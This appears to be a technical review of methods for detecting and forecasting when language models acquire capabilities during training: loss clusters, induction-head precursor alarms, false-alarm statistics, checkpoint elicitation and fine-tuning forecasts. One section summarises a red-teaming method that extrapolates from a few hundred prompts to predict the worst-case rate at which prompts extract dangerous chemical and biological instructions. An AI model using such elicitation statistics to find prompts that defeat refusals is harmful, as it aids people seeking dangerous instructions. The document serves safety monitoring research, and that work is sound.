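A team could estimate λ during a run, because the calculation needs only the current checkpoint. Finding the stage boundaries depends more on hindsight. Hoogland and colleagues first smoothed the curve, and their boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. In practice, a team could confirm a plateau only after the curve had started to rise or fall again.

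The sampling took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about six for training the model. Using fewer walks, the researchers reduced the compute for sampling to roughly that of training. Each full estimate took 4,000 steps, which is 8% of this short run. That share would be smaller in a longer run if 4,000 steps were still enough, but a much larger model might need more.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) raises a more basic problem with the sampling. In a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the usual settings let the walk move each weight by several times its typical size. This changes the model's predictions, so the result no longer describes the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. If a restoring force is strong enough to prevent this, it almost entirely determines the result.

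Ji and colleagues used a more careful sampling method and compared its estimates with a mechanism they had identified independently. They had switched off parts of the model to find 26 attention heads and other components that help it close nested brackets in the right order. At the final checkpoint, components with a higher estimated λ tended to have a larger effect when switched off, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. This second comparison is less fair because they had not identified the mechanism on natural text, but natural text is what a monitoring team would have.

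### Finding groups of tokens at a single checkpoint

The same kind of sampling can also group tokens. For each token and each attention head, researchers check whether random changes to the head that raise the overall loss raise the loss on that token even more. This quantity, the susceptibility, is a covariance with its sign reversed:

χ = −Cov(change in overall loss when only the head changes, token's loss − overall loss)

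A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it makes the prediction worse. Tokens with similar values across all heads probably depend on the same mechanisms, even if the model learned to predict them at different times.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in a fully trained Pythia model with 14 million weights. Their algorithm found 510 clusters of tokens, such as words that open a sentence, variable names in mathematics and opening brackets in function calls. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different technique, had found in a somewhat larger Pythia model. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one small network.

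These clusters come from one checkpoint, so a team could look for them mid-run and check whether a new one had appeared since the previous search. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four checkpoints of the 3-million-weight model this way. They plotted the susceptibilities as a map and found a group of spaces and line breaks that gradually separated from the other tokens. The group seems to belong to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces.

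This is probably the clearest example of discovering an unnamed structure during a model's development. However, the researchers had coloured the map by eight predefined types of token, including spacing, so they already had the category that made the new mechanism visible. The approach also relies on sampling around the checkpoint, so a team would have to address the problem Ji and colleagues describe before trusting it in a large model.

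### Spectral warnings

Spectral methods track changes in the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix that describes the network or its training. These values, called the matrix's spectrum, measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. A change in their pattern may indicate that training is about to enter a new phase, even if the loss hasn't changed yet.

*The Spectral Edge Thesis* (Xu, 2026) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. A spectral gap, the difference between neighbouring values in the spectrum, changed before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay (which continually shrinks the weights) and in none of the 24 runs without it.

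The first result is encouraging because the signal came before a real change in ability. But grokking typically occurs when a small network sees the same examples many times, which is unusual in large training runs. This kind of warning also shows when something is changing but not what, so the team would have to find the affected tokens by other means.

Some spectral measures miss such changes. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and their sum in a small model that learned linear regression from examples in its input. These measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries found with λ.

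Ji and colleagues used a related matrix, the Fisher information, which describes how quickly a model's predictions change as its weights change. They computed its spectrum for 144 components at all 154 checkpoints of the billion-weight model, so this kind of measurement is feasible well beyond toy networks. When a component's total curvature changed between checkpoints, the effect of switching it off tended to change too (median correlation 0.51). But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when they compared each component's curvature with the typical effect across all components. The measure therefore mostly followed a trend in the whole model and gave little information about which mechanism was forming. Two other measures from the same study were more specific to each component.

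### Making sense of a flagged cluster

A cluster has no name, so someone has to work out what it contains, usually by reading the examples nearest its centre and looking for what they share. This works well if every example is an opening bracket, but a skill such as tracing how data flow through a program may help predict words that look unrelated. People tend to find a pattern in any ten examples, so the team needs to test a proposed description on new text. It can use paired documents for this, as it does for slices.

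If the description holds, the team can treat the cluster as an ordinary loss slice and test whether the model can use the skill in a task. At five minutes each, reading the 510 clusters from the 14-million-weight model would take more than 40 hours, and a large model would probably have many more clusters at each of many checkpoints. Language models could do much of the first reading. Kendiukhov lists automation and scaling to larger models among the field's main unsolved problems.

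The clusters that researchers have found so far concern grammar, arithmetic, formatting, and the notation of code and mathematics. None corresponds to a dangerous capability, because the models had only 3 to 40 million weights and were too small to do anything dangerous. So nobody knows whether a skill like exploit writing would form a recognisable cluster or be spread over hundreds of ordinary ones.

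### Training with grouped losses

Groups of related examples could also be used to change training itself, so that abilities arrive more gradually and are easier to notice. One informal proposal replaces the usual average loss with

L = Σ ℓ_g²

where ℓ_g is the average loss on group g. Squaring gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. A group with a loss of 3 nats pulls on the weights three times as strongly as an equally responsive group with a loss of 1. The model would then have little reason to perfect its poetry while it still couldn't multiply.

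The proposal is to group examples whose gradients point in similar directions, since these probably depend on the same parts of the model. Defining the groups by hand would again require a list of abilities. A more elaborate version uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions among the gradients and lets each example belong to several groups to different degrees. It also avoids having to choose the number of groups. The groups would change as the model learned.

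One objection is that abilities transfer, so a model that improves steadily at two grouped skills might suddenly become able to combine them in a third that no group covers. The proposal's author thought such a sharp jump would be odd, since success at the combined task should depend on success at its parts, but conceded that real models might behave differently. When a task has many parts, even this dependence produces a steep rise, as in the example of the 30-token command.

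A more serious objection is that reweighting examples may change what the model learns as well as when it learns it. The balance of common and rare items in the training data affects whether a transformer learns to use examples from its prompt. A model trained on grouped losses might therefore lack some general abilities and look safe in tests, then acquire them quickly if somebody fine-tuned it on ordinary data. The proposal's author accepted that this would be bad, and said developers were unlikely to adopt the method if it made models much worse.

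The proposal included no experiments. The closest evidence is the reweighting experiment by Wang and colleagues, which did not make the drops in loss any more gradual. That result is unfavourable but not conclusive, because they used a different weighting rule.

The formula would also permanently give extra weight to unpredictable text, because its loss stays high. And because each group counts equally whatever its size, a rare skill would get far more training than it normally does. If one of the groups contained working exploits, the model could learn to write them sooner under the new loss.

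## Forecasting an onset from internal precursors

Loss slices and clusters of tokens can reveal a change only once it has begun. A team would have more time if it could detect a necessary earlier step, such as the formation of a component that the new ability depends on. One well-understood precursor is part of the mechanism language models use to copy from earlier in their input. Howe used it to forecast when individual small models would learn to copy.

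### Induction heads and the heads that form first

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and a later sentence begins with "Mrs". A model can guess "Dursley" without knowing anything about the name, by finding the earlier "Mrs" and copying what came after it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call attention heads that do this "induction heads".

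The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head matches the current token to that record and makes "Dursley" more probable. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the process into five steps, of which the previous-token head performs the first two, and attributes the abruptness of the change to interactions between three groups of steps. The induction head can't make the match until the previous-token head works, so the previous-token head is a precursor. This dependence also explains why ordinary models with a single layer never form induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues saw the two kinds of head form in this order in a small language model.

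Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion weights. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed while the difference was growing.

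This transition appears in the overall loss as a small bump, where the curve falls more steeply than just before or after. Copying, like grammar, matters in almost any text, so learning it moves the average. The loss does not fall on every token, though. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it fell on the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys" but rose on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

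The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest for small models. When the researchers switched these heads off in small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from later context disappeared. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine each token with the one before it, and one-layer models then acquired the ability too. For the large models, they had only a correlation, based on about 15 checkpoints per model.

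### Hidden progress measures

Earlier work had found internal measurements that change before an ability appears. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network quickly memorised its training data, which contained 30% of the possible sums. It learned to solve the rest only after about 10,000 passes through those data, a delay known as grokking.

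The researchers analyzed the trained network and found that it turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and computes the answer from the result, using five particular frequencies. They then computed two new measures on earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only those five frequencies and a constant term. The excluded loss is its loss on the training sums after the five frequencies are removed.

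Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, the ordinary loss was flat on both old and new sums, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The network was therefore already coming to rely on the general method. The loss on new sums dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

Researchers call such quantities hidden progress measures. These two could not have served as an alarm, because calculating them required the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network. They also say they had no way to predict when the drop would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, finds that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is still retrospective in this way.

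### Predicting the onset from the training settings

For induction heads, a team can estimate the onset before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes (the number of passages per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per passage). They fitted the formula

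N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where N is the number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form, B is the batch size and C is the context size. Doubling the batch size raises N by 55%, but since each step then contains twice as much text, the heads form after 23% fewer steps. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

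For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 passages of about 2,048 tokens per step, the formula puts the onset at roughly 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no copying in Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens and strong copying at 2.1 billion, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude but too early.

The training data determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text, controlling how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token had the same successor as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, the heads formed if the successor was the same at least 30% of the time. When it was the same only 10% of the time, they never formed, however often tokens recurred.

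A formula like this predicts the same onset date for every run with the same settings. Fitting it took dozens of training runs, and nobody could fit one for an ability that no model has yet acquired.

### Forecasts for individual runs

Howe tested whether the precursor can predict differences between training runs that are identical except for their random seeds. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which passages repeat at varying distances, so a model can't copy by counting back a fixed number of positions.

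Another 15 were negative runs, which Howe designed so that the capability could not form. Ten used the same language without any repetition, which left nothing to copy, and five used one-layer models. Negative runs make it possible to measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often the alarm sounds in runs where the capability never forms.

The alarm went off when the previous-token score of a first-layer head, which measures how much attention the head gives to the preceding token, reached 0.10. Onset was defined by the absolute criterion described earlier, a copying advantage of 2 nats. Onsets came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, in nearly the same order as the alarms (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm preceded the onset by a median of 975 steps, about 15% of the steps from the start of training to the onset.

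Howe compared this with an alarm that sounded when the training loss fell below a threshold. Howe chose the best threshold in hindsight, but the median lead time was still only 50 steps, and in the worst case the alarm sounded 25 steps after the onset. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but a rule can rank runs perfectly by detecting each onset as it happens, which gives no warning. The models' copying also improved slightly before the onset, but the timing of this improvement did not predict the timing of the onset (correlation −0.03).

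In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061, so there were no false alarms. The one-layer models produced none either. Howe had expected the precursor to form even without repetition and reports that this prediction failed.

Howe then turned the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. Howe used half of the 30 runs to calibrate intervals meant to contain 90% of onsets. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained all 15 onsets in the other half. Predicting the same onset step for every run would have required an interval 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30. The precursor therefore makes the forecast considerably more precise, although onset timing did not differ much between runs.

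For the blind tests, Howe fixed the whole rule in advance, published it and scored it once on new runs. The forecast interval contained 10 of 10 onsets in the test with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and 9 of 10 in the test with a new artificial language. Median lead times were about 1,000 steps in both tests, and the alarm did not go off in any of the six negative runs.

### When the precursor is useful for its own sake

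The first artificial language made the test easier than it would be in practice. A model needed just the current token to predict the next one, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying. In natural language, knowing the previous word helps with many predictions.

Howe tested for false alarms using a language in which the next token also depends partly on the token before the current one. In 10 runs where the models could not learn to copy, the alarm went off in all 10, between steps 650 and 4,400. The previous-token head had formed because it helped with ordinary prediction, so its appearance did not indicate whether copying would follow.

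With a second condition added, the alarm sounded only if the previous-token head had formed and the model had also begun to copy slightly better at the same check. This combined rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that did learn to copy, the order of the alarms matched the order of the onsets exactly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. An alarm based on copying alone gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs.

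This failure is probably the most important result in the study for dangerous capabilities, because most of their components have harmless uses. Being able to follow how data flows through a program, for example, helps a model write exploits, but it also helps it fix bugs. An alarm based on that skill would sound for almost every model trained on code, including models that never learn to write a working exploit. To reveal this problem, the negative runs have to include models that have the component without the capability, not only models that lack both.

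### A delay that grows with the run

The fixed delay of 975 steps passed the first two blind tests partly by luck, because neither test changed the speed of learning much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the time between alarm and onset became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

The alarm sounded at a roughly constant fraction of the time to the onset. Across 80 runs, the median was 0.843, and the middle half of the runs lay between 0.825 and 0.865. A team can therefore estimate the onset by multiplying the alarm step by about 1.19. Howe noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, so it needed its own blind test. The new rule predicted an onset between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and all five onsets fell in that range at a learning rate that no earlier run had used.

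The new rule is more flexible than the fixed delay but less precise. If the alarm sounds at step 5,400, the forecast runs from step 5,994 to step 7,344, a range of 1,350 steps compared with 300 for the fixed delay. The five multipliers in the blind test were much closer together, between 1.16 and 1.23, so a larger sample might justify a narrower range. Nobody knows why the proportion is about 0.84. Howe hypothesizes that the skills a model is learning compete for the same updates to its weights.

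### The same order in public models

Howe also checked whether the precursor comes first in models from other developers. In the Pythia models, the copying advantage at 1.07 billion tokens was 0.022 nats, but the previous-token score was already 0.37. At the next stage, the copying advantage was 9.7 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 16,000.

OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the same order. A first-generation model had a previous-token score of 0.43 at 8 billion tokens and passed the copying test at 12 billion. A second-generation model had a score of 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when repetition still made its predictions slightly worse. The combined rule from the trap language would presumably not have triggered at that checkpoint, because the model showed no sign of copying. The model could copy by the next checkpoint, at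 21 billion tokens.

These checkpoints confirm the order of events but can't test a forecast. Howe points out that public families offer one run per configuration, though *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs for each of five small Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The larger obstacle is that the saved checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000. If the alarm sounded at step 512, Howe's proportional rule would predict an onset between steps 568 and 696, where there are no checkpoints to test the prediction.

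*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) provides independent support. Xu followed Pythia, OLMo and a third model, each with about a billion active weights, and measured roughly how many independent directions each head's output varies in. For every head in the sample that became an induction head, this measure was elevated at or before the first checkpoint at which the head met the criterion for induction. This includes cases with no lead time, so the result is weaker than Howe's.

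Xu also found that the heads responsible for copying change during training. Only about a third of the heads that belonged to the mechanism either when it formed or at the end of training belonged to it at both times. A team that monitored only the heads identified in a finished model could therefore miss the ones that matter early on. Searching all the heads at every checkpoint is safer.

### How to score an early warning

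Howe's rules for judging forecasts could apply to any indicator, including loss slices. A team should report lead time and correlation together, since the training-loss alarm had an excellent correlation but almost no lead time. It should choose thresholds on one set of runs, freeze them, and score them once on runs that nobody has looked at. It should also measure false alarms on negative runs, with at least five in each group used for fitting or testing. Howe adopted this minimum after a rule fitted with only one negative run proved worthless.

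A run that stops before the capability appears may not be a negative run, because the capability might have appeared a week later, in which case an alarm would have been correct. Howe therefore records such runs separately from runs in which the capability could not form.

These rules also exposed failures in Howe's earlier grokking experiments, which covered 466 runs. One forecaster combined several signals and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. Most of that warning disappeared when Howe changed how the networks trained, because the signals that had prevented false alarms no longer behaved as before. A simpler signal still gave warning but produced more false alarms. On one set of arithmetic tasks, no forecaster could keep the false-alarm rate to 5%, because blocked runs showed more apparent progress than runs that were about to succeed. A label-free indicator that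 had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning mostly detected Howe's own interventions.

Perfect scores on small tests are also limited evidence. An interval that contains only 60% of onsets would still contain five out of five about 8% of the time. Howe's correctly combined alarms gave no false alarms in 33 negative runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% (at 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a team would need 59 negative runs without a false alarm.

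### Why most alarms can be false

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% may be too high if the capability is rare. Suppose a company trains 20 models a year and monitors each for 50 dangerous capabilities, which makes 1,000 combinations of model and capability. The capability appears during training in 10 of these, and the alarm sounds in 9 of the 10. It also sounds in about 50 of the other 990, where the capability never appears. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms, or 15%, are correct.

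The result depends heavily on how common onsets are. The table assumes that the alarm always catches 90% of them.

| Combinations with an onset | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 30% | 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% |

The same alarm therefore deserves more trust for a capability that the previous model almost had than for one that seems remote. Before training starts, the team should write down its rough estimate of how likely each onset is, because it will be tempted to adjust that estimate after an alarm.

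An alarm that is correct 15% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the probability of an onset from 1% to 15%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. But if each alarm led to a week of expert testing, the company would spend about 50 weeks a year on false alarms, and people might start to ignore the alarm.

A second check that takes little compute would help a great deal. If it also has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 90% of onsets, and its errors are independent of the first alarm's, about 2.5 false alarms and 8 correct ones remain, so 76% of the remaining alarms are correct. Independent errors are hard to get. In the trap language, a second alarm based on another measure of the same previous-token head would have been wrong in the same 10 runs. Howe's combined rule worked because one signal came from inside the network and the other from its behaviour, and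 the two failed for different reasons.

### What a frontier developer would lack

Howe says the experiments do not establish that forecasting works for frontier models. They cover one capability, copying, which is harmless and which large models acquire in the first 1% or 2% of training. Howe ran all of them on a single consumer graphics card.

A team also has to know which precursor to look for. For copying, researchers already knew this from years of work on small networks. Barez and colleagues list a few other precursors, such as the attention patterns that form before grammatical ability and the circuits for recalling facts that form during a plateau, before a model's factual knowledge improves rapidly, but these also precede basic skills. Nobody has identified an internal component that reliably forms before a model can write exploits or plan the synthesis of a pathogen. Such abilities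 may not have a single precursor if they depend on many components that a model can combine in different ways.

Frontier developers also train only one model at a given size and configuration, so they have no group of runs to calibrate an interval on. They could calibrate on small models and hope that the proportion of 0.84, or its equivalent for another capability, holds for large ones. Howe's models all had one or two layers, which is too narrow a range to judge whether it would.

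Differences between random seeds make a single run harder to predict. Van der Wal and colleagues found that basic abilities appear at similar stages in most runs, with two outliers among the 410-million-weight models. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which also uses ten runs per Pythia size, reports that some abilities appear abruptly and at random times, when a model learns the attention pattern the task needs. Overall loss may not distinguish such runs. When Zhao and colleagues retrained a language model with 80 seeds, the training losses formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, even though the runs divided into groups that succeeded and failed at the task.

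A large developer could probably copy negative runs sooner than any other part of Howe's method, and something close to them already exists. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, which filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge but otherwise trained normally. A developer could run a proposed biology alarm on checkpoints of such models and count how often it goes off. Some of the models should still learn general laboratory reasoning, since otherwise the test would miss the kind of false alarm that Howe found in the trap language.

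## Testing checkpoints: elicitation and frequency

An alarm from a loss slice or an internal precursor is only a reason to test the model. To find out whether the model has the ability, evaluators must have it attempt the task. Halfway through pretraining, such tests tend to underestimate the model's ability because it may not respond to the prompt as a question, and a high learning rate can hide some of what it has learned. Good elicitation removes as many of these obstacles as possible. A thorough test can take weeks, so the team also has to decide how often to test.

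### Prompts that a base model can follow

A base model may respond to a question with more questions, as if writing an exam. The usual fix is a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the real question. The most natural continuation is then an answer in the same format.

A formatting failure can look like a missing ability. In the retraining experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the versions that never learned the answer format scored close to 0% on a four-option test, although guessing would have given 25%. A score well below chance therefore suggests a formatting problem and is weak evidence of the model's ability.

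Some benchmarks are poorly suited to base models, whatever the prompt. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes selecting benchmarks whose scores are stable during training and agree with the models' ranking after post-training.

### What a high learning rate hides

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains why the loss falls faster once engineers lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining. It compares training to following a river through a steep valley. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream quickly but also makes them bounce between the hillsides, which raises the loss. When the learning rate falls, the weights settle near the river, and the loss drops to reflect progress the model had already made.

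Lowering the learning rate before testing a checkpoint can raise its scores substantially. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) split off three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model during training and lowered the learning rate in each, finishing at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly in every copy once the rate began to fall. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a longer run did worse than models whose whole training ended at 20 or 40 billion.

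Comparisons between runs can mislead for the same reason. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), higher learning rates gave worse results during pretraining, but the final scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

A team can copy a checkpoint, train the copy briefly with a falling learning rate, and test the result while the main run continues. If each branch uses 2% of the main run's compute, ten branches add 20%, so branching from every checkpoint isn't practical.

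Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints takes far less compute than training a separate branch with a falling learning rate, and *WSM* (2025) derives a theoretical link between the two methods. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), averaged models did better than finished branches early in training and about as well later. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used averages to track its model without separate branches. Their advantage over single checkpoints shrank during the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens, when the main run's learning rate was also falling. Averaging mixes in older weights, which could dilute an ability that appeared only in the newest checkpoint, so it is safer for a safety team to test that checkpoint as well.

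A simple correction might be enough for the loss. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that lowering the learning rate reduced the loss by a nearly constant 2.45%. Diffusion models generate text differently from ordinary language models, but if the same figure held for ordinary models, a mid-run loss of 0.76 would fall to about 0.74 after the rate was lowered. A fixed correction is unlikely to work for test scores, because gains can vary by task. When the LLM-jp-4 engineers lowered the rate again after about 10 trillion tokens, scores improved especially on multi-step reasoning and school mathematics.

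### Many attempts at each task

Suppose a model's true success rate on each of 50 tasks rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. If a test allows one attempt per task, the model would almost certainly score zero both before and after the increase, so evaluators would miss a hundredfold improvement.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, dealt with this by sampling answers until a set number, r, passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They usually set r to one or two and gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

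A success rate estimated from one success is rough. If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 10% chance that the first success comes within 105 attempts, which would make the estimate at least nine times the true rate. Waiting for more successes makes the estimate more reliable but takes more attempts.

With this finer measurement, small models turned out to improve steadily on tasks where ordinary tests showed nothing. The researchers fitted the formula

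success rate ≈ exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of weights and c and α are constants. They fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best method predicted a success rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, and the actual rate was 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four such predictions. On a task that involves guessing films from emojis, the forecast was 0.31% and the result 0.26%.

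Five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns did not follow the formula. Success on them grew faster and faster with model size, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. They show mathematically that a chain of reasoning steps would instead produce a slowdown, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. Their only evidence is that a formula with two mechanisms fits the curves better. If they are right, a forecast made while the weaker mechanism dominates would be too low, and for a safety team, underestimating a capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

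Repeated sampling needs an automatic check of each answer and doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where repeated guessing soon finds the right answer. It also takes a lot of compute for long tasks. If one attempt to break into a practice network takes an hour, 100,000 attempts take more than 11 years of machine time. If evaluators run only 100 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

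More recent work uses pass@k, a version that takes less compute. It gives the model a fixed number of attempts, k, and counts the task as solved if any attempt passes. *MaP* (2025) combines pass@k, which reduces noise in the test, with checkpoint averaging, which reduces fluctuations in the model.

### Estimating the worst prompt from a small sample

A model's success rate also varies with the prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested only a few hundred prompts to estimate how effective the best of many thousands would be. For each prompt they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They gave each prompt a score of −log(−log p), ranked the prompts, and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts.

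Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million attempts, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 100,000 will work 1.7% of the time, even though none of the prompts tested so far would have looked alarming.

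The researchers tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. In a more realistic test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and predicted whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time. They were right in 75% of cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each prompt more efficiently and then applies similar statistics to untested prompts.

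Jones and colleagues tested two base models as well as models trained to refuse harmful requests. A harmful answer can be rare because the model has learned to refuse, even though it is able to give one. In a half-trained base model, the more likely reason is that the model can't yet produce the answer. Their method doesn't distinguish between these cases, and they did not test it on half-trained checkpoints. It also relies on later prompts resembling the tested ones, whereas an attacker will keep changing prompts until one works.

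### Light fine-tuning and forecasts from it

Fine-tuning on a small set of solved examples elicits abilities more strongly than prompting does, and it imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning makes abilities appear in weaker models than few-shot prompting does, and that with more examples they appear in even weaker models. They used this to forecast when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

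They plotted test scores against pretraining loss L and described them with a flat line that bends upwards at a loss E:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score before the ability appears and A is how steeply it rises afterwards. After fine-tuning on D examples, the bend comes at

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights on different numbers of examples and fitted both formulas together. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gave the predicted onset without fine-tuning. Larger models with 7 and 13 billion weights provided the true answer.

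| Task | How much more compute the first model with the ability needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If these ratios held within a single run, a team could predict an onset in week eight from checkpoints saved by week two at best and week four at worst. But the researchers counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true onset. The total drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's own held-out text was not much larger than that. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but a 0.1-nat margin could cover a large part of a modern run. One forecast on GSM8K also failed, although an earlier one had succeeded.

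Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, competitive programming, on which the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion), but no such model existed to test the prediction. They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its formation. They also suspect the method works less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

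A recent training run supports the basic idea, though it did not test the forecasting formula. *No Second Run* (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights on 11.8 trillion tokens and judged its checkpoints partly by fine-tuning each one slightly. At times the base model's scores seemed to stagnate while the fine-tuned scores kept improving. The paper also used several test protocols and took the best score to estimate the model's ceiling. Taking the best score also makes sense for dangerous abilities, because an attacker needs only one method that works. However, the highest of several noisy scores overestimates the ceiling on average.

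When the ability being tested is dangerous, the solved examples used for fine-tuning may be dangerous too, and the fine-tuned copy is more dangerous than the checkpoint. The team should use harmless examples of the same skills where it can, and protect the copy at least as well as the main model.

### One run is a single draw

When a developer uses small training runs to predict when an ability will appear in a large one, the answer can depend on the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tested ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes on short tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, so an ability may appear earlier in a large run than small runs suggest.

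Averages can hide such differences. If seven of ten small runs score 0% and three score 90%, the average is 27%, which is far from any run's score. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in models that learned to turn statements into questions. When 10% of the training sentences pointed to the correct grammatical rule, some seeds scored 0% and others 80% to 100%.

In the same researchers' experiments with counting and addition, accuracy improved steadily with model size for some seeds and jumped for others. The average over all seeds changed gradually even where the most common result jumped. At some sizes in the counting task, the average fell as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

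It is therefore better to report separately how many runs succeed and how well those runs do. Even so, a few small runs may all fail to acquire the ability. If 20% of runs acquire it, the chance that five runs all fail is 33%. The large run might still succeed, so five failures don't justify skipping its tests.

### How far apart the tests can be

Suppose success on a task rises from 10% to 90% while training compute grows by a factor of 1.5. If the team tests only after each fourfold increase in compute, the whole rise can happen between two tests. The chance of this is 71% if the rise is equally likely to start anywhere on a logarithmic scale of compute.

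To be sure of at least one test during the rise, the team must space neighbouring tests at most 1.5-fold apart in compute. Covering a fourfold range takes log 4 / log 1.5 ≈ 3.4 such steps, so the team needs four intervals, with compute growing by a factor of 1.41 between tests.

Even so, the test might come near the end of the rise. The table is based on the assumptions that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, and that one test came just before the rate reached 10%.
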